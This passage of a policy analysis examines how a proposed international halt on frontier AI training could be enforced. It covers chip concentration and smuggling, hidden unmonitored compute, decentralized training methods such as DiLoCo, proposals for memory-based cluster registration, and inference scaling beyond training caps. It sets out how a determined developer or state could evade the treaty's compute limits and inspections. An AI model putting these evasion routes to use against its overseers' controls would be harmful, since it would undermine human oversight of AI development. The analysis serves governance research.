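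Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By country, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States and China could therefore put more than four-fifths of this compute under inspection without other countries' help. The other 18%, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, is spread across the rest of the world.

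A halt aimed only at the leading developers would miss most of the hardware. The five largest (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI) together used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, based on the sum of the medians in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is less than a third of the stock. Much of the rest is in the same cloud companies' data centers and runs advertising systems, search features and other customers' models.

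### Why a falling share can hide a growing amount

The arithmetic of unmonitored compute is simple:

unmonitored compute = unmonitored share × total stock

If the stock grows 2.5× a year, the unmonitored share has to fall by 60% a year to keep the unmonitored amount constant. The table shows what happens if inspectors cut the share by 50% a year instead. The 1% starting share is an assumption, since no one has measured the true figure. The last column assumes each chip performs 990 trillion operations a second, the same speed the treaty's designers use.

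| Start of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Unmonitored share | Unmonitored amount | FLOP it could do in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 50 million | 0.5% | 250,000 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 125 million | 0.25% | 310,000 | 10^28 |
| 2029 | 310 million | 0.125% | 390,000 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

An enforcer who reported these shares would seem to be winning, yet the chips available to a cheater would have almost doubled in three years. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the absolute quantity matters, because even if a large share of chips remains easy to track, the rest may be enough for a large secret training run. Shares decide who is ahead in a race between countries, but the threat under a halt is that someone trains a dangerous model, and the FLOP needed to do that do not rise when the rest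 of the world buys more chips.

Take 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.05% of a stock of 20 million. Running for a year at 990 trillion operations a second each, they would do:

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use 300 times the draft treaty's cap and more than half the compute that Grok 4 took. If methods improved 10× over the year before the run, the model could match one that needed 3 × 10^27 FLOP at the start of that year. To keep the world's unmonitored compute below 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have had to account for 99.95% of the stock at the start of 2026. With a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, they would need to account for 99.98%.

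The calculation is a worst case because it assumes that one group controls all the chips and either has wired them together or has some way of joining small sites into one run. If the 200,000 unmonitored chips in the table's first row were split among 5,000 universities and small companies with 40 each, none of them could do such a run alone.

Actual ownership figures show the same effect. Companies outside the five largest owners held 37% of the stock in early 2024 and 29% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents by March 2024, so these smaller owners' holdings grew from about 0.9 million to nearly 6 million even as their share shrank. Most of their chips are in ordinary commercial data centers and would be easy enough to find, but there are now six times as many of them.

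Outsiders know where only a minority of the chips are. The data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cover 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI's map of large data centers covers less than half of the stock, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Governments can find more of the chips because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. But Barnett worries that governments may also add to the problem, since one that expects a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, and many would refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers.

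### Smuggled chips

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether a government can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but many have arrived there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world stock, a third of all the compute in China, and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the time.

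The largest known case came to light in 2026, when US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The charges are unproven, and the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half did. Another 50,000 chips are unaccounted for at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

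The publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The biggest source of uncertainty in estimating the total is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumed that they catch about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, Epoch AI estimated the total from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers that journalists had found by the volume each seemed to handle. That gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion.

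| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its Chinese-side estimate on the CNAS method. Customs records provide more independent evidence. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

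Smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The compute added worldwide grew 2.7× in that time, so smuggled chips stayed at 3–4% of the new supply.

Prices help to explain the demand for smuggled chips. Before April 2025 Chinese companies could legally buy the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. They spent almost $18 billion on the equivalent of 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 for each. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and smuggled chips usually resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because the chip runs finished models better than its raw speed suggests, but a buyer who wanted raw computation got far more for the money on the black market.

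Smuggled chips might still be monitored under a halt. Selling them is legal inside China, and many buyers are ordinary companies, so if Beijing joined a treaty, it could order them to declare what they own. But smuggled chips often lack the formal records that investigators would use to check such declarations, so Washington would have little way to know whether a Chinese register was complete. Many of the sales are also small. Vendors told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the draft treaty's designers doubted that states could find clusters of that size.

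### Legal exports and China's own chips

The US has both tightened and loosened its chip export rules. It tightened them in 2023, banned the H20 in April 2025, and allowed it again that July, after which China restricted H20 imports. In May 2026 the US government cleared sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory, to Chinese firms. Under the licensing policy, exporters are asked to show that these sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

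Renting advanced chips used to be easier, because Chinese companies could generally use them in data centers outside China without breaking the rules. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In *Chips*, the research firm Gavekal expects the rule to squeeze China's AI companies sharply, depending on how Washington enforces it. Gavekal also expects Beijing to tolerate some of the harm if the rule speeds up the adoption of Chinese chips.

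These policies have mixed effects on how easily a halt could be enforced. Legal sales increase the amount of compute in China, but they leave a record of invoices and serial numbers. A chip rented in Malaysia stays in a known building with an owner who can switch it off, so ending the rental trade may make it harder for outsiders to see Chinese AI development. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that export controls help by keeping compute in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to agree to inspections.

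China's own production is small compared with Nvidia's. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei has published an ambitious schedule for faster chips and larger systems, and recently brought parts of it forward. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think export controls block the improvements that would matter most. Huawei's large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

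These numbers are large by the standard of a halt, though. Huawei was already shipping the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s a quarter in early 2024, more than four times the 10,000 in the calculation above. Seven percent of Colossus 2 is probably about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster that size could reach the draft treaty's cap in under six hours. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. A halt therefore needs inspectors in Chinese chip plants as well as Taiwanese ones, and American pressure on TSMC cannot replace those inspections.

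### Few factories and visible sites

Some facts about hardware make a halt easier to enforce. Outside China, the chip supply chain still depends on TSMC, ASML and a few makers of specialized memory, and the supply of that memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. CNAS notes that new capacity takes years to build. No one can build a second TSMC in secret, and Barnett considers an entirely new way of making chips without giant plants speculative and unlikely soon.

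Barnett concludes that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024 and recommended following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Rapid growth makes this approach more effective. With additions growing 2.5× a year, about 60% of all AI chips are less than a year old and 84% are less than two years old. If states had begun registering every new chip at the start of 2026, registered chips would outnumber unregistered ones by the end of the year. But each year without a register adds more untracked chips than all earlier years combined. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

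The biggest AI data centers are getting easier to see as they grow. The record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI, which has no police powers, tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits, so no government could run a project this large in secret for long.

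A cheater would not need a data center that large. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computation, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 16 megawatts, as much as about 12,000 American homes. That is still conspicuous on a local grid, but many factories use as much. Epoch AI finds that chips' computation per watt doubles about every 2.7 years, so the same cluster built with the chips of 2029 would need about 8 megawatts. Inspectors looking for heat and power lines would have to find smaller targets each year, even if the amount of illegal computation stayed the same.

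### How long chips last

Chips wear out, so if production stopped, the world's stock would eventually shrink. How quickly depends on how long chips last, which experts dispute. Epoch AI considers three to six years typical. It does not subtract retired chips from its totals because so much of the stock is new.

Developers usually stop using chips long before they fail, because newer ones do more work for each dollar and each watt. For leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years depending on the design. Across all notable models, the median was closer to two years. If a halt stopped chip production, there would be no newer chips to switch to, so owners would have a strong reason to keep old ones running longer.

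In a simple model of chip wear, production stops after a period of 2.5× annual growth, and every chip lasts the same length of time, either exactly three years or exactly six.

| Years after production stops | Stock left, 3-year life | Stock left, 6-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | 0% | 84% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Because most chips are young when production stops, the number of working chips declines late. If chips last six years, almost all would still be working three years into a halt. By then, at Ho's rate of 10× a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would no longer exclude today's best models. Real chips fail at scattered times, so the decline would be more gradual, and some chips would last much longer than average.

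The surviving chips matter most in hidden clusters. If half of the unmonitored chips failed every three years, the 200,000 in the earlier example would take 13 years to fall to 10,000, a decline of 1.26× a year. By the slowest estimates of software progress at a fixed scale, the compute requirement falls by about 1.6× a year, so the hidden chips would become more dangerous as a group even as they broke down. Wear would outpace software progress only if the chips failed much faster or the treaty's restrictions on research worked. Wear would reduce unmonitored compute at all only if no new chips escaped the register to replace the ones that failed.

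## Training one model across many small sites

Chips scattered over many buildings threaten a halt mainly if someone can use them together to train one model. Distributed training does this by linking chips at several sites, though the links are slower than those inside a data center. The draft treaty's 16-chip registration limit works best if small clusters can't easily combine, so every improvement in distributed training weakens it.

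### One company or many owners

A single company can link its own large data centers, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Many separate owners can also pool their chips over the internet with no central organization in charge. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call the first kind distributed and the second decentralised. They urge policymakers to distinguish between the two because many writers use the words interchangeably and the two kinds pose different problems for governments.

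Companies link data centers mainly because no single place can easily supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The sites would process each batch of text in about five seconds, then exchange results in about a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The run could reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

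Training runs like this give inspectors more sites to visit, but the sites are easy to find. Even the smallest of the 23 would draw 300 megawatts, nearly twenty times what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw, and the company would need permits to lay fiber across state lines.

Pooled training uses much smaller sites and ordinary internet connections. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research want to use it to produce models that a few large companies don't control. Kryś and colleagues estimate that investors had put about $145 million into such firms by mid-2025. A developer trying to break a halt in secret would own all its sites, as a large company does, but the sites would be small and the links between them slow, as in a pool. Pooled runs are therefore the best evidence of what such a developer could do.

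### Why slow links are a problem

The standard way to spread training over several sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After each batch, each site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight. The sites average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start the next batch. Since the gradient has one number for each weight, each exchange moves about as much data as the model contains.

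Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Each number takes 32 bits and has to travel out and back:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3's training involved about 235,000 of these updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. At the same speed, a developer who wanted each exchange to finish within ten minutes could train a model with only about 600 million weights.

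### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, and its main idea is that sites can train alone for long periods between exchanges. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for H steps, with no contact with the others.
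3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the starting weights, and begin the next round from the result.

With M sites, the average in the fourth step is:

average change = (1 / M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − weights after H steps)

The update treats the average change in the weights as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes forward. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original researchers got much better models this way than by simply replacing the weights with their average. If H is 500, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of performance at that setting.

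Compression makes each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each change's rounded value and 12 for its position. That took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each, so traffic fell 146-fold. Each site saved what it left out and added it to its next round, so small changes were delayed instead of lost.

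That run used 30 local steps per round. Together with the compression, this cuts traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which in theory reduces Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to a little over one year. A later version of DiLoCo avoids much of the remaining delay by sending the weights a section at a time while training continues.

Data parallelism also requires every site to have enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each site only some of the network's layers. The sites must then send each other the intermediate results for each piece of text, which normally takes far more traffic than data parallelism, but Pluralis found a way to shrink those results up to 100-fold. The method also works better for larger models. As layers get wider, the data passed between them grows in proportion to their width, but the computation grows with the square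 of the width, so a slow link delays training proportionally less.

### What is lost as sites multiply

Copies of a model trained separately at different sites diverge because each learns from different text, and averaging them gives a worse model than training one copy on everything. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces training efficiency by a factor of 1.5, so the result is as good as a central run with two-thirds of the compute. If every further eightfold increase in sites raised the compute needed by another factor of 1.5, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP of a central run. No one has tested DiLoCo with anything close to 10,000 copies.

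Google's results are more encouraging for developers. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights on eight separate groups of chips, and the models matched ordinarily trained ones on standard tests at every size. One 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text questions, against 70.1 with the ordinary method. A modest loss of compute might barely affect such scores, so these results don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate. The researchers also found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

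A cap on training compute also applies to the operations wasted by training across many sites. If a distributed run takes three times as many FLOP as a run in one data center, a developer who stops at 10^24 FLOP gets a model that a data center could have produced with a third as many.

Post-training is easier to spread out. Reasoning models learn partly by attempting a problem many times and strengthening whatever led to good answers, and most of the computing time goes into the attempts. Separate machines can make these attempts using a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to post-train a 32-billion-weight model, INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues point to tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but it is unclear whether scattered training was the cause. The draft treaty caps post-training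 of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have trouble enforcing that limit on scattered machines.

### The runs so far

The table shows the main public runs since 2024. The FLOP figures for Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B use the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

| Run | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Training FLOP | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
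| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites, over the internet |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at a time, over the internet |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Four regions of the United States |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, over the internet |
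| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips in five US data centers |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 showed that the basic method worked across continents. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging results, so the chips were busy 82% of the time. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but its sites spent only 70 seconds exchanging results for every 20 minutes of training, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time.

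In a comparison by Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, but it did worse on several tests of common sense. Anyone could join the training run without approval, and software scored each contribution so that useless or dishonest ones didn't count. But each participant needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every site would have had to register under the draft treaty.

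Pluralis-8B came closer to strangers training a model on home computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven stages and let people join, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as H100s in a data center would have. But it used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute. Pluralis also controlled the service that admitted new machines and the servers that stored progress, so a government could have stopped the run by shutting down one company's systems.

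Orion-100B has more weights than any of these but hardly counts as a trained model. Its developers stopped after two days because of the cost, when it had been trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes it as a test of the system, which trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. All the chips were in professional data centers, which had much faster connections than a typical home.

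Google's work may matter most for a halt in the long run, because it comes from a leading developer with its own reasons to improve the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training Google's 12-billion-weight model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronization would have allowed. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. It also lets training continue when a whole group of chips fails, and it can mix chips of different generations. Google wants these features so it can use spare and aging hardware, but they would also help a hidden network that might lose sites without warning and had to use whatever chips its owner could get.

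### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs pooled across many sites used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs in data centers. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× a year for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five years or slightly more. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold and doesn't expect pooled training to reach the frontier this decade.

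More recent runs suggest that growth has already slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, a growth rate of roughly 5× a year, the same as at the frontier. Neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B used more compute than Covenant-72B. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20× rate began with tiny experiments, and such fast growth from a small base rarely lasts.

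Epoch AI is optimistic about the engineering but thinks gathering enough chips will be harder. It compares pooled training with two earlier projects that combined many people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. An AI training network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as it took to train the leading models of 2023 and 2024. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth roughly $30 billion. The same money would build an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI thinks pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and keep up their growth for another three to six years.

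Folding@home and Bitcoin are only loose comparisons. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is very different from protein simulation, so Folding@home's raw speed doesn't translate directly. Bitcoin pays its participants automatically, but a training network would need money to pay the owners of chips that could be rented out elsewhere.

A halt would stop legal frontier runs from growing, so a pooled network growing at 20× a year would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years instead of five. But pooled networks grow by publicly recruiting strangers, and once the runs were illegal, police could join them too. The networks might keep their present size in countries outside the treaty, but they seem unlikely to keep growing at the old rate in countries that enforced it.

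For the draft treaty, the relevant comparison is also its cap of 10^24 FLOP, not the distance to the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half of that amount, so a run slightly more than twice as large would break the cap. Better methods would make a model trained in such a run more capable each year, even if the network of sites never grew.

### What registration by size misses

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 modeling study, Rahman concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed FLOP threshold even if states limited the size of unregistered clusters, although the cost would rise steeply with the scale of the run. Rahman works at MIRI, and the study found a weakness in MIRI's own draft treaty.

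The result is more certain for small runs than for large ones. Rahman took the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and no more than 16 billion weights, then extrapolated them to networks up to 250 times larger. Covenant-72B, the most recent check on Rahman's model, did better than several of its assumptions. Rahman also assumes, in the evader's favor, that a secret developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs and would keep a run going for up to two years. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

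Low-communication methods need at least as many chips as ordinary training, and usually more, because a scattered run wastes compute. Kryś and colleagues make this point in defense of export controls, and it also applies to a halt. An evader has to buy the extra chips, put them in more places and hire people to look after them, and each of these steps leaves traces.

### Closing the gap

Rahman's main proposal is to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. Existing rules and proposals measure clusters only by how many operations they can do each second, but some chips have more memory for their speed than others. A cluster just below the draft treaty's limit can therefore have several times the memory of 16 H100s and hold a much larger model. Under the proposal, owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the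 amount in 16 H100s.

An evader who obeyed the memory limit could train a model small enough to fit at each site, but it would soon gain little from additional compute. Splitting a larger model between sites would waste compute and slow the run, because its layers would have to exchange data constantly. Rahman estimates that the rule would require about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half. The limit would affect few legitimate users, since research workstations and single eight-chip servers have at most about half the memory allowed, and the graphics cards in film-rendering farms use a different kind of memory.

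The memory limit depends on split training staying inefficient, but it is becoming more efficient. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were both trained with the model split between sites, and both runs kept more than 60% of the efficiency of chips in one place. Pluralis-8B is small and the Orion-100B run was very short, so neither shows how efficient a long run would be at 100 billion weights or more. If later runs confirm these figures at that size, the memory limit will raise an evader's costs by less than Rahman expects.

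Other measures aim to find the chips, money and people involved. Rahman's ratings of the options, below, are one researcher's judgments, not measurements.

| Measure | Effect on private evaders | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
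| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip register works better against scattered training than against most other kinds of evasion, because scattered training needs more chips for the same result. Engineers could strengthen the register by building chips whose location can be checked. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. Chips could also require a license that expires unless the authorities renew it. Most chips already in use have neither feature, and since training runs can now mix old and new hardware, the older chips would stay useful to an evader until they wore out.

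Whistleblower programs could start at once, because they need no new technology. A secret data center might need only a small, trusted team, but hundreds of sites need buyers, installers and repair staff, any of whom could report the project. Rahman proposes following the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would similarly reward reports of chip smuggling, and Rahman suggests extending such rewards to reports of unauthorized training.

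Financial investigators would also have useful evidence. The hardware for a large scattered run costs many millions of dollars, and a buyer who split the purchases into small orders would be acting like a money launderer who breaks up deposits to stay below reporting limits. Banks and tax authorities already look for that pattern. Evaders would also have to choose between a long run, which gives informants and investigators more chances to notice it, and a short one, which needs more chips and sites.

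These methods are much weaker against governments. A state can buy chips through its own agencies, keep the purchases out of commercial records and threaten anyone who talks. Rahman gives no measure a high rating against states, which matters because the draft treaty mostly has to reassure states about each other. Short-notice inspections have some track record between states, since the United States and Russia used them on each other's nuclear sites. Finding one training site could lead inspectors to the rest, but a run that uses Google's latest methods would continue without that site, so inspectors would have to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

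## Capability bought by running a model longer

A cluster that is too small or too poorly connected to train a strong model can still run one, and a model often does better when it runs for longer. Inference scaling means improving a model's performance by using more compute each time it runs. A cap on training compute does not limit this, so a developer could obey a cap of 10^24 FLOP and still end up with a system that performs like one trained with much more.

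### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to run a model longer is to let it write more before it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, learn during post-training to work through a problem in a long chain of text, checking their steps and going back when something looks wrong.

A user can also ask for many separate attempts and keep the best one, or take the answer that comes up most often. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call longer reasoning sequential scaling and multiple attempts parallel scaling. The arithmetic of parallel scaling is simple. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

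1 − (1 − 0.05)^N

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. But someone has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that must pass a test and hard for an essay. Extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

Agents combine both methods. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes a step, such as running code, then reads the result and chooses the next step. It can keep going for hours by replacing the older parts of its record with a summary, and it can hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, that one job can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own long reasoning.

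### The trade between training and inference

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time for a task. A developer pays for training once, while the extra working time costs money on every task.

Within limits, training compute and inference compute can replace each other. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI that a developer could use about a tenth of the training compute and keep similar performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. They plotted the combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance as L-shaped curves. Near the corner, more of one makes up for less of the other, but along the arms, adding one kind of compute gains almost nothing unless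 the other grows too.

Researchers compare such gains using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Ho's figure of about 10 for the first reasoning models includes the benefits of both learning to reason and reasoning for longer.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for the second part, which amounts to this formula:

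effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

The exponent comes from estimates that ten times the inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times the training compute, which gives exponents between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on slightly less than 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes just under 10^24 FLOP. The model normally uses 10,000 tokens on a task. The table shows what the formula predicts if the model's owner lets it use more.

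| Tokens per task | Inference FLOP per task | H100 time at full speed | Equivalent training FLOP | Range for exponents of 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 seconds | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 100,000 (10×) | 2 × 10^16 | 20 seconds | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| 1 million (100×) | 2 × 10^17 | 3 minutes | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 100 million (10,000×) | 2 × 10^19 | 6 hours | 6 × 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^28 |

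With 100 times the tokens, the model would perform like one well above the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, without its developer breaking any training rule. The last row is the case that worried Ord, who warned that a 10^24 FLOP model might perform like a 10^27 one. The equivalent training compute in that row would slightly exceed Grok 4's, but the row also extrapolates the formula furthest beyond the evidence.

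The evidence for the first two steps is reasonable. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to compare groups of models trained with different amounts of compute. The 10^25 FLOP group reached a score of 70% with about 111,000 tokens, and the 10^24 FLOP group needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14, which would make the exponent nearly 0.9. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. The reasoning model R1 shows the same effect. According to Caparelli Piochi, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

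### What tests with larger budgets found

The most careful measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results from runs of up to 50 million tokens, far more than most testers allowed. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. The average run at the highest limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

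Three months later, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and five times without it. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual level in published tests.

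| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

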